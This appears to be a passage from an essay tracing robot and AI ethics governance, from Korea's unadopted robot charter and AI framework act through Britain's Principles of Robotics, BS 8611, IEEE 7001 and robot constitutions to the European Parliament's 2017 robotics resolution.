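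Another explanation is that Korean policy put promoting the industry first. Jang (2018), in a report for the state's legal research institute, found that Korean law concentrated on developing and spreading AI and had barely begun to address its social effects. The fourth robot plan, of January 2024, fits this explanation, since its four main tasks concern competitiveness, a wider market, a robot-friendly environment and government support (Hwawoo, 2024). But the charter was also meant to promote the industry, so this priority explains why the ministry began the project as well as why it might have lost interest. If the ministry wanted to reassure buyers of home robots, it had less reason to finish the charter once there were few buyers.

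Park and colleagues also argue that the debate about AI absorbed the one about robots. This could explain why the 2018 revival failed, but not why the draft sat idle for nine years before the Korean debate on AI took off in 2016. The division of work between ministries may have mattered too. The robots act belonged to the ministry responsible for trade and industry, while the science ministry led on AI ethics and had no draft robot charter to finish.

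The charter went unadopted mainly because the public lacked contact with robots and the government had no deadline. Article 18 let the government adopt the charter without another vote in parliament, so official inaction was enough to stop it and opponents did not need to defeat it.

### AlphaGo and Lee Luda

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Go is popular in South Korea, and most people had expected the game to remain too complex for a machine. The match made AI a subject of national discussion, which the charter had never done for robots. In December the government published a master plan that listed an ethical and legal framework among its main tasks.

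AlphaGo had brought attention to AI without harming anyone, and the mood was mostly one of fascination. Lawmakers introduced six related bills between 2017 and 2019, including one on robotics, but the bills' titles emphasised promotion, and all six lapsed in May 2020.

In December 2020, the company ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female college student. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month. The chatbot chose its replies from a database of sentences written by real women in their twenties, and users soon found it making discriminatory remarks and disclosing personal data. At a 2025 workshop in Seoul, reported by Choi in *Shaping AI*, the researcher Yubeen Kwon explained that much of the database came from private messages people had given to a dating-advice service.

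ScatterLab withdrew the chatbot, and South Korea's privacy regulator opened an investigation in January 2021. In April the regulator fined the company and ordered corrections. ScatterLab had collected the messages without proper consent. The regulator rejected its defence that this was scientific research on data stripped of identifying details, because the company had not removed those details well enough and sending users whole sentences from private conversations was not research.

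The draft charter had also covered data protection, but the regulator needed no AI ethics document because it had a statute, powers of investigation and an identifiable company. The government had issued new ethical standards for AI on 23 December 2020, the month the chatbot launched, but these had no legal force against ScatterLab either.

The company did change its conduct. In 2022 it announced ethics principles, trained a model to detect abuse and penalised abusive users. It reported that on average 99.78% of a test version's output was non-toxic, and it launched a rebuilt chatbot that October. The privacy order can explain the changes to data handling, but it did not cover rude or discriminatory replies. Public anger and the company's wish to sell the product again better explain its work on those. Kwon concluded that ethics matters when people apply it in particular interventions, and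 she named the market, users and regulators among the forces that made the chatbot acceptable.

Park and colleagues regard the scandal as a warning to the whole Korean technology industry. It sped up a movement that had already begun. The messaging company Kakao had issued an algorithm ethics charter in January 2018, and Samsung had followed in 2019. After the scandal, the internet company NAVER published AI principles in February 2021, and the mobile carrier SK Telecom did so in May.

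### The principles of 2018 and 2020

In 2018, the science ministry, an agency for the information society and a forum on information culture jointly issued Korea's first official ethics principles for AI. The four headings were publicness (roughly, that the technology should serve the public good), accountability, controllability and transparency. The guidelines named developers, providers and users as responsible.

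These four principles from 2018 went further than the charter because, according to Park and colleagues, their content appears in Article 62(1) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, a general law on digital technology. Including something in a statute does not necessarily create a duty backed by a penalty, as was already clear from the robots act. But the Framework Act contains the principles' requirements, whereas Article 18 of the robots act only permits someone to write a charter.

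The 2018 document's principles of accountability and controllability resemble the 2007 draft's coverage of responsibility and human control. Hwang and Park found only one of their 14 topics, human dignity, in both documents. Their table probably understates the overlap, since it does not list control or responsibility for the 2018 text, although they are two of its four principles. But both ideas were common by 2018, and a different ministry was in charge. The resemblance is too general to show that the charter was the source.

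The 2020 standards, with three basic principles and ten requirements, have a clearer origin. An expert group studied existing principles in Korea and abroad, wrote a draft and consulted interested parties for a year. Korea had recently chaired the expert group behind the OECD's AI principles. Park and colleagues found the content conventional and the treatment of industry more distinctive. The standards called for self-regulation and for avoiding unfair burdens on companies pursuing legitimate profits. In May 2021 the government followed them with plans for training, a checklist and a public forum.

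Park and colleagues think the similarity between company principles and government guidance shows the government's influence on industry. They may be right, but companies and the government could also have drawn on the same foreign principles, and Kakao published its charter before the government issued its first guidelines.

### The AI framework act

After the Lee Luda controversy, lawmakers disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. A bill of July 2021 asked developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy and set no penalties. A rival bill that November placed specific duties on the makers of high-risk systems. When a combined bill followed in 2023, companies objected to its rules on high-risk AI, and civil society groups to its preference for permitting a technology first and regulating it later.

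The National Assembly passed a new compromise on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purposes include protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The chapter on trust begins with ethics, covering AI ethics principles in Article 27 and self-regulatory ethics committees in the private sector in Article 28 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The word "obligation" appears only in the headings of Articles 31 and 32, which cover transparency and safety.

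The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) explains that Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and to label AI-generated content. High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, transport, hiring and loans. The list does not include household robots, which the 2007 drafters had in mind. A household robot could still qualify in another way, for example as a medical device, or the government could add household robots by decree.

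The safety duty in Article 32 applies to the largest models. The draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) over the whole of a model's training. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk to safety or basic rights. Operators may then have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Foreign companies are covered if their systems affect Korean users or markets. The law firm Baker Botts describes official guidelines for carrying out the duty, which include three ways to measure computing power and advice on deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

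Critics attacked the act from opposite directions. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argued that computing power does not reliably predict risk and that the country's AI safety institute should test systems after their release. The criticism of the threshold is fair, since a small model in a hospital can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. But a regulator can apply a compute threshold before release, while testing deployed systems finds problems only once people are using them. At the Seoul workshop, Yeo-kyung Chang of the Digital Justice Network complained that the act bans no technologies outright and exempts defence and national security. The 2007 charter had a similar military exemption, but such exemptions are too common for this to be evidence that the act borrowed from it.

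Unlike the charter, the act can be enforced. It provides for penalties and administrative fines, and the science minister may investigate companies. The fines are lower than those in the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Jeon (2025) reports in *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* that before the law took effect, the government promised "minimum regulation". By December 2026 the act had been in force for less than 11 months, too short to judge its effect on how companies build and test AI.

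There is good evidence that the charter influenced one Korean law, the robots act of 2008, which names and defines the charter. The commerce ministry had started the charter a year earlier. For the AI framework act, the evidence is weak on all three tests. Neither its purpose clause nor its article headings mention robots or the charter. The clearest institutional link is the South Korean government as a whole, which is too broad to count as a carrier of the charter's ideas because different ministries were responsible. Both texts address human safety and responsibility, but by 2024 these themes had many other sources, including the EU's AI Act, which Korean legislators had studied closely. The most unusual parts of the 2007 plan, protection of robots from abuse and standards for rebuilding and destroying them, have no counterpart in the AI act's headings.

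## 2010 onwards: Britain's Principles of Robotics and technical standards

While the Korean draft went unused, two British research funders produced a shorter text that reached a standards body. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council held a robotics retreat for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group wrote five principles, which EPSRC published online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) later reprinted them in a journal with minor corrections.

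Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and one of the 14 authors, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the organisers required no written result, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The funders feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted the media to pay less attention to people who promoted fear of robots. The participants added two points that the funders knew would anger some of the researchers they supported: robots cannot be responsible parties in law, and nobody should deceive users about what robots can do.

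### The five principles

Under the first principle, nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. Most of those present would have preferred a rule without the exception, but armies already used robots as weapons. Bryson writes that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would have made the document less likely to have any effect. The exception leaves a rule for civilian life. The commentary compares robots to knives and farmers' guns, which most societies control without banning.

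Under the second principle, humans are the responsible agents. Designers and operators should ensure, as far as practicable, that robots comply with existing law and respect fundamental rights, including privacy. Boden and colleagues describe a robot that watches a vulnerable patient around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The data may help the doctors, but the patient also has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment. The group suggested off-switches and limits on how long data is kept.

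Under the third principle, robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security. An earlier draft protected the right of manufacturers and owners to build "self defence" into a robot, such as an electric shock for thieves. The group deleted that phrase and noted that its position was now stricter than existing law.

The fourth principle took the longest to word. Under this principle, designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The group had robot toys in mind. Once a child is attached to one, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge the family for meeting them. A robot may still seem intelligent, as long as people can find out what it really is. Some roboticists objected that a companion robot cannot relieve loneliness without some deception. Bryson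 answered that experiments could settle this, and that people already become attached to fictional characters without believing they are real.

The fifth principle is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain registers the keepers of cars but not the owners of dogs and cats, and the group thought robots should be treated like cars. It suggested a register, or a searchable online licence for each robot naming its maker and the person who acquired it.

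The EURON Roadmap had called for identification numbers on robots in 2006, and had also pointed to cars as an example. It may have influenced the British principles, but Boden and colleagues do not cite it, and both groups could have taken the idea from number plates independently. Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist and one of the British authors, certainly knew the Roadmap a few years later, when he described it to a parliamentary inquiry as the first European work on the ethics of robotics, in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Alan Winfield (ROB0070)*. His evidence does not show that he or anyone else used it at the retreat.

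### Robots as tools

All five principles depend on the claim that a robot is a tool, so a person is always responsible for what it does. The group based this claim on two familiar objections to Asimov's laws: a robot cannot foresee every harm to people, and the law has to address the humans who design and use robots. A robot that injures someone is therefore a faulty or misused product, like a power tool, and its maker cannot escape liability by claiming that the robot is a new kind of being.

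Bryson also argues that because robots have owners and owning a person is wrong, nobody should build a robot that would count as a person. She adds that the principles themselves do not go this far.

The claim's weakness is that it establishes that someone is responsible, but not who. A care robot may run one company's software on another's hardware and learn a bad habit from its user. Boden and colleagues accept that the designer and user might share the fault, and leave the division to existing liability rules. But *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they only partly controlled. A register could make this worse if it names the owner, because the owner would then be the easiest person to find.

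Researchers still hold this claim but have become more cautious about applying it. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a 2023 seminar in Germany, still assigns responsibility to humans, not machines. It also describes several "responsibility gaps" with technical, social and legal causes, which often need complex solutions. The paper cites the 2006 Roadmap's tradition and later standards, but the idea of human responsibility is now too common to trace to the British retreat.

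### The 2016 review

In April 2016 a workshop in Sheffield reviewed the principles after five years. The European Commission's *Workshop on Principles of Robotics* (2016), a notice of the event, lists the criteria as validity, sufficiency or generality, and utility. Participants voted on 14 proposed amendments, additions and reflections, and passed nine. The group that wrote the principles still left them unchanged when it later published them in the journal, explaining that revision was not the purpose.

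Szollosy (2017), one of the editors of the journal's special issue, was much harsher. His paper, *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, argued that the effort had "failed to create an enduring set of principles" for research in robotics and AI. He blamed the participants' inadequate understanding of what it means to be human, and his subtitle asks whether they were defending an obsolete humanism. This is a serious objection to the philosophy, since the whole document depends on a sharp distinction between people and tools. But his judgment that the principles had not endured was premature, since within weeks of the workshop a standards body had published a guide that used them.

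Bryson defended the principles' status as policy as well as their content. She argued that anything that guides action is policy, so the principles are policy to the extent that governments, reviewers and companies treat them as necessary guidelines. She thought a policy document should be hard to change, and took the principles' anniversary as a sign of stability, though she admitted that none of the authors she had spoken to was entirely happy with the text. By her definition, the principles' status depends on whether they are used, and celebrating an anniversary is poor evidence of use. In a 2023 update she added that the OECD's AI principles were the same five in a slightly different order, but even if so, the resemblance does not show that the OECD borrowed them.

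### BS 8611 and ethical risk assessment

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots, on 30 April 2016. There is unusually good evidence that the principles influenced it. Boden and colleagues state that the standard incorporates them. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account in the trade press, confirms that the clause on ethical guidelines draws on the EPSRC document among other sources. Two people also carried the principles into the BSI working group. Winfield was a member, and Bryson (2016) recalls in a blog post that she attended two or three meetings as a "participating observer". She calls the standard "heavily influenced" by the principles, citing its inclusion of deception and anthropomorphism as hazards.

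Engineers had long assessed the risks of machinery by listing hazards, judging how likely and severe the harm would be, and then reducing the risks that were too high. BS 8611 extends this method to ethical harm, which covers damage to people's psychological well-being, society and the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm. The standard lists 20 hazards and their risks in four groups (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental), with advice on reducing each risk and checking that the reduction has worked.

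Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried the method on an imaginary teddy bear. The bear recognises its owner's face, tells stories through an online chatbot, crawls, and lets parents watch and listen remotely. The table gives some of their results.

| Hazard | What could happen | Risk | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a function that makes the bear "sleep" |
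| Deception | The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Parents' over-trust | Parents come to rely on the bear as a child minder | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Weak security | Hackers take over the cameras and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| No data log | Nobody can find out why an accident happened | High | Build in a secure local recorder |

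The decision on child minding shows the method can do more than add warnings, because a company that followed it would lose a selling point. But no company had to make that decision about a real product. Winfield and Winkle also concede that psychologists have no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust, so the ratings are judgments, and a team with little imagination will miss risks. Two of the hazards in the table, weak security and the missing data log, were not among the 20 in the standard, so the event recorder did not enter technical standards through the first edition of BS 8611.

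BS 8611 also includes a general test: a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. This is useful for a robot that lifts patients, because its risk can be compared with a nurse's. It is little help with a machine that seems to be alive, because a human carer poses no equivalent risk of deception.

According to its foreword, BS 8611 is guidance, and nobody may claim to comply with it. BSI withdrew the first edition on 27 March 2023 and replaced it with a revised one, updating the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification. In its earlier notice of the proposed revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI attributed the revision to new ethical issues brought by new types of robot. The intended users listed in BSI (2023) include designers, managers, operators and systems integrators.

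### From Bristol to the IEEE

The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots* describes how Winfield's career connects the British principles to the next group of standards. His public-engagement projects led EPSRC to ask him to co-organise the 2010 retreat. The principles then prompted the formation of the working group for BS 8611, and his part in both led to an invitation from the standards arm of the IEEE. There he co-chaired the committee on general principles for *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE's report on the ethics of autonomous systems. He also proposed a standard on transparency, which the IEEE accepted, and chaired its working group. The university wrote this account for Britain's national assessment of research, so it had a reason to emphasise these connections. Bryson and the trade press support the part about BS 8611, and the IEEE's documents support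 the part about transparency.

The IEEE completed two of these standards in 2021. IEEE 7000 describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. A project team identifies the values of the people affected by a system, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. The standard leaves the choice of values to each project. It came out of the same IEEE programme, but it has no link to the British principles comparable to Winfield's role.

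IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, has closer ties to the British principles. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft standard shortly before its completion and opened their discussion of definitions by quoting the fourth principle. Two of the co-authors, Wortham and Theodorou, had earlier asked what that principle's demand for transparency meant in practice, in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (2017).

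In the British principle, transparency means that users can tell that a robot is a machine, whereas in IEEE 7001 it means mainly that people can find out why a system acted as it did. The introduction to the published IEEE standard credits the latter idea to *Ethically Aligned Design*. The requirement closest to the British wording is that a system should identify itself as autonomous at the start of an interaction, which Winfield and colleagues attribute to a proposed "Turing Red Flag" law. Although the citation and other links to the principles are real, the evidence that the principles shaped the content of IEEE 7001 is weaker than for BS 8611.

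### A care robot under IEEE 7001

The working group had to define transparency in a way an assessor could check. It set levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At each level, the assessor only has to check whether a stated feature is present. The table gives the levels for two of these groups, using the simplified version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published.

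| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation or visualisation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
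| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

*Robot Accident Investigation* uses an imaginary accident to show what the levels are for. Rose, an elderly woman, lives with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. She climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard, slips and cannot get up. The robot raises no alarm, and a neighbour finds her some time later, with the robot wandering about the flat.

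With a level 1 recorder, investigators could watch the scene. At level 2 they would also find that the robot's sensors had been producing bad data, which the investigators in the story trace to a cleaner who regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant. At level 3 they would see that the robot had decided to ask for help aloud, and at level 4 that it did so because it had lost its connection to the flat's central hub, which it needed to detect falls. It had been telling Rose about a network fault she probably did not understand. The investigators recommend a backup connection over the mobile phone network and a message to a maintenance engineer if the main one fails.

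The levels for users would have mattered before the accident, because at level 4 Rose could have asked the robot what it would do if she fell. If it had answered from its design, it would have said that it would call for help, which would have been false on the day of the accident. A system's explanations can be wrong when it has faults it hasn't detected. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge a related danger and cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

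A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a care robot with a decent manual and no recorder would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want makers to report the level for every group. They expect makers to choose the levels they need through an ethical risk assessment, for which they recommend BS 8611. The standard sets no minimum for care robots, so a maker that wants to save money can choose low levels.

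### The ethical black box

Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, had proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an event recorder, which they called an ethical black box. Level 3 for accident investigators requires a recorder that follows an existing standard, but no such standard existed for most robots. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft of a standard and invited comments.

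The recorder in the draft stores dated entries on what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what it decided. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. This conflicts slightly with another of the draft's aims, because a robot that used the recorder to answer "why did you just do that?" would have to read from it. Winfield and colleagues admit in a footnote that reading from it would break their own rule.

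One of the draft's compulsory fields holds the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot. This field puts the fifth British principle into a form that a programmer can implement, and Winfield worked on both the principles and the draft. The fields for decisions, the reasons for them, camera images and sound are optional, presumably because robots differ so much. A maker could therefore follow the draft and omit the information that investigators would want most.

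The Roadmap called for something like an aircraft's black box 11 years before Winfield and Jirotka made their proposal. Winfield knew the Roadmap, so it may have influenced him. But the 2022 draft does not cite it, and traces the idea to flight recorders, introduced in 1958, and to recorders in road vehicles. Both proposals drew on aviation. Likewise, the Roadmap's earlier date does not show that it influenced the logging duties that the EU's AI Act later placed on high-risk systems.

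Winfield's group wants the recorder both to help prevent accidents and to establish accountability, two purposes that aviation keeps separate. Air accident investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident, and safety bodies restrict the use of their evidence for punishment or lawsuits so that people will speak openly. IEEE 7001, by contrast, includes lawyers among the groups to whom a system should be transparent. A manufacturer that expects its logs to be used in court has a reason to record as little as possible. It is also unclear who would investigate. *Robot Accident Investigation* ends with the question of whom to call after an accident with a social robot. National agencies investigate air accidents, but care robots had no equivalent agency.

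### Physical safety and access to the market

Rules for physical safety developed separately and owed little to the ethics documents. Industrial robots have killed people since at least 1979, when Robert Williams died at a Ford casting plant. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites a US government count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The traditional safeguard was to put the robot in a cage, but this is impossible for robots that have to touch people, such as those that help someone out of bed.

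Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry addressed this problem in July 2007 with safety guidelines for next-generation robots, which would work among the public. It asked companies to assess the risks and reduce them, beginning with the design, as was ordinary in machine safety. The ministry's Korean counterpart was drafting a charter that same year.

In 2014, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, which sets safety requirements for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, machines that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people, but excludes toys and medical robots. The hazards it addresses include battery charging, the robot's motion, wrong autonomous decisions, and people's failure to notice the robot. It treats wrong decisions as hazards because they could injure someone, and it does not cover deception or loneliness.

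The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. One part applies to robot manufacturers and the other to companies that install robots. ISO revised the standard in 2025, incorporating earlier guidance on robots that work beside people and adding cybersecurity requirements.

These standards are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores them may struggle to sell its robots. In the EU, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets the safety requirements of machinery law before selling it. If the manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may prove safety in another way, but then it must show for itself that the machine meets those requirements. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, describe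 two similar mechanisms. A licensing body can refuse permission to operate a system that does not meet a standard, and a government can require compliance in its purchasing contracts, which affects suppliers throughout the supply chain.

In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, Winfield hoped that ethical standards would spread in the same ways, helped by ethically aware customers and by engineers who press their employers. He suggested that licensing authorities might make IEEE 7001 compulsory. BS 8611 is a poor candidate in its present form because it does not permit claims of compliance, so an authority cannot demand compliance with it.

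### How widely companies use the standards

Independent bodies certify products against ISO 13482, which is direct evidence that the standard is used. Panasonic obtained a certificate in 2014 for Resyone, a care bed with a section that converts into a wheelchair. A certificate shows that an outside body checked the product, but not how much safer the standard made it.

There is little evidence that companies use the ethical standards. Companies cannot be certified to BS 8611, so there are no certificates to count, and nobody appears to have published a survey of how many robot makers use it or IEEE 7001. The University of the West of England had an incentive to list commercial users in its submission. Its example from the robotics industry was Sastra Robotics, which referred to the IEEE's initiative in a statement on ethics. It also named UNI Global Union, a federation of more than 650 unions,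 which demanded in 2017 that employers' AI systems carry an ethical black box. Neither example shows that a company changed a product.

Researchers use the documents. *Robot Accident Investigation* came from a publicly funded project that planned to stage three accidents with real robots and volunteers, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, cites IEEE 7001. A member of BSI's robotics committee now chairs a group drafting a companion guide on sustainable robots, according to the University of Manchester's *Committees*. In March 2026 Winfield discussed his continuing work on new standards in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148*. So the British principles have had a lasting influence on the people who write standards, but their effect on robots in homes remains unproven.

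### Humanoids and robot constitutions

Humanoid robots pose a physical hazard that the older standards did not cover. The usual emergency stop cuts the power, which makes a factory robot arm safe but causes a two-legged robot to fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. The same year, an IEEE study group reported on what other standards humanoids would need, focusing on classification, stability and interaction with people.

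China has also returned to the broader language of the early charters. In July 2024 a group of Shanghai organisations issued governance guidelines for humanoid robots. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that their robots protect human dignity and do not threaten human security, and should set up warning and emergency systems. The wording recalls Asimov, but the duties fall on the makers, as they did in the British principles.

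Google DeepMind has revived Asimov's approach of giving rules to the machine. In January 2024 it described AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposes tasks for robots in office buildings and then checks them against a written "Robot Constitution". Some rules follow Asimov's, including one against injuring a human being. Others are more practical and exclude tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months the system ran 52 robots, up to 20 at a time, and collected 77,000 trials.

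In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write rules from images and reports of real injuries, then amend the rules when they led to bad results in difficult cases. They tested these sets of rules, called constitutions, on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an action would be desirable. Answers given using the best generated constitution matched human judgments 84.3% of the time, more than those given using constitutions written by people or no constitution.

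This weakens one of the British group's 2010 objections. A robot still cannot know every way a person might come to harm, but a language model can recognise many of them and apply a rule written in plain English. With an agreement rate of 84.3%, however, people would still reject roughly one answer in six, which is far too many for a robot alone with someone like Rose. The group's other objection, that the law must address people, is unaffected, since Google DeepMind chose the rules and put the robots to work. In addition to the constitution, its engineers made AutoRT's robots stop automatically when the force on their joints passed a limit, and required a human supervisor with an off-switch to keep them in sight.

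## 2012 to 2018: the European Parliament's Charter on Robotics

The European Roboethics Roadmap listed liability as a problem without offering a solution, and the British group left it to existing law. RoboLaw, a project the EU funded from 2012 to 2014, made liability a main subject. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers from several European universities examined whether existing law was adequate for robots. According to the project's own *Final Report Summary*, in the EU research database CORDIS, manufacturers and researchers had asked for such work because they could not judge their legal risks.

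### RoboLaw's case-by-case advice

RoboLaw's researchers saw no case for a single law covering all robots. A surgical robot and a self-driving car have too little in common, and in many fields legislators could adapt existing laws. The project therefore studied automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots in detail. It published its advice to legislators in 2014 as the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*.

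EU medical device rules covered the safety of surgical robots but not whether surgeons knew how to use them, so the researchers proposed special training and a final exam leading to a European certificate. They also worried that fear of lawsuits might keep manufacturers from selling automated cars. Weaker liability would reduce that fear, but it would also remove a reason to build safe cars, so the researchers preferred to rely on insurance. They recommended seriously considering the Swedish system, in which people hurt in a car claim from that car's insurer.

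The project also considered whether a robot could be a legal person, as a company is. No country it studied allowed this, though legislators could in theory change the law. The robot would have to be registered, own property and have someone to represent it in court. CORDIS describes the property requirement as harder to meet than registration.

RoboLaw's ethicists examined the values at stake in each use of robots and refused to write a general framework. They concluded, for instance, that people might sometimes put privacy or freedom ahead of safety in automated cars. The European Parliament later relied on RoboLaw's legal analysis, but its ethical charter covered all of robotics.

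### The vote of February 2017

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, presented a draft report to the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in which she warned that AI more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's control over its own creation, and even human survival. The committee's final text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), kept only the statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), contains the same statement and a request for research into long-term risks. These two passages are the closest the resolution comes to the central worry of today's AI safety governance.

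The full Parliament made further cuts. It removed the committee's request that the EU examine a tax on robots' work to pay for retraining people who lost their jobs. The International Federation of Robotics was relieved, telling Insurance Journal (2017) that a tax would have harmed competitiveness and employment. Delvaux had also asked for a debate on a universal basic income, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reports that she was bitter when this was rejected. She blamed a coalition of liberals, conservatives and the centre-right European People's Party.

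Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to its press release, *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017). Its online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The official roll call, in the Polish edition of the minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), confirms the press release's figures of 123 against and 85 abstaining. More than 40 of the members who voted against were liberals, although by Delvaux's account their group had just helped to remove the parts on jobs.

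### What Parliament asked for

The resolution did not change any law. Only the European Commission can propose most EU legislation, but Parliament may request a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Parliament used the resolution to request a directive on civil law rules for robotics, mainly rules on who pays for damage.

Parliament also considered it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". This is difficult with automated cars. Members pointed out elsewhere in the resolution that a driver needs time to react when the car unexpectedly hands back control, and nobody is really in control during those seconds. Parliament's version for surgery was more practical, with a human surgeon making the initial plan and the final decision to carry it out.

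Paragraph 12 calls for advanced robots to have an event recorder that stores data on every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. It adds that people must always be able to get an AI system's computations in a form they can understand. Engineers could build the recorder in 2017, but no manufacturer could have met the second demand for a large neural network, because nobody could fully explain its computations. Under the annex, the source code, input data and construction details should be available for the investigation when a smart robot causes an accident. The Roadmap had asked for a black box in 2006 without specifying who could open it.

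The European Parliament wanted an EU-wide register for certain kinds of advanced robot and asked the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and AI. The agency would have had its own budget, regulators and outside experts in technology and ethics. It could have run the register, monitored robots in use and recommended regulation. None of the earlier robot codes had proposed a permanent body with so much technical expertise.

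On liability, the resolution mostly sets out options. Suppose a supermarket's shelf-stocking robot breaks a customer's foot after staff have spent months training it to work around people. Under strict liability, the customer would have to prove only the injury and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. Under the risk management approach, liability would depend on who had been able to reduce the risk, perhaps the manufacturer or the supermarket. Parliament left the choice between these approaches to a study by the Commission. In either case, it favoured compulsory insurance, with a fund for victims of uninsured robots, as many countries have for cars.

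Parliament also proposed that the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater that trainer's share of responsibility should be. This could perversely make a supermarket that trained its robot carefully for a year more responsible for the broken foot than one that put its robot to work after a day.

### Electronic personhood

Parliament asked the Commission to explore six options. The last and most controversial was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament did not ask for this status to become law, and it stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

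The argument for giving robots their own legal status starts with robots that learn. Under fault-based liability, a victim has to find a person who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. If the robot learned its behaviour from its own experience, there may be no such person. A robot with legal status and a fund attached could pay the victim without anyone having to be found at fault. The law already treats companies as legal persons, although they are not human.

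However, a robot has no money except what people give it. Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund would pay the same victim without creating a new kind of legal person. Another of the six options would have limited the liability of manufacturers who contributed to a fund, which could give them less reason to build safe robots. Members raised similar objections in the debate on 15 February, recorded in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, opposed shifting all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers because she wanted users to be active and responsible too. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Delvaux began by assuring members that nobody was proposing to equate robots with people.

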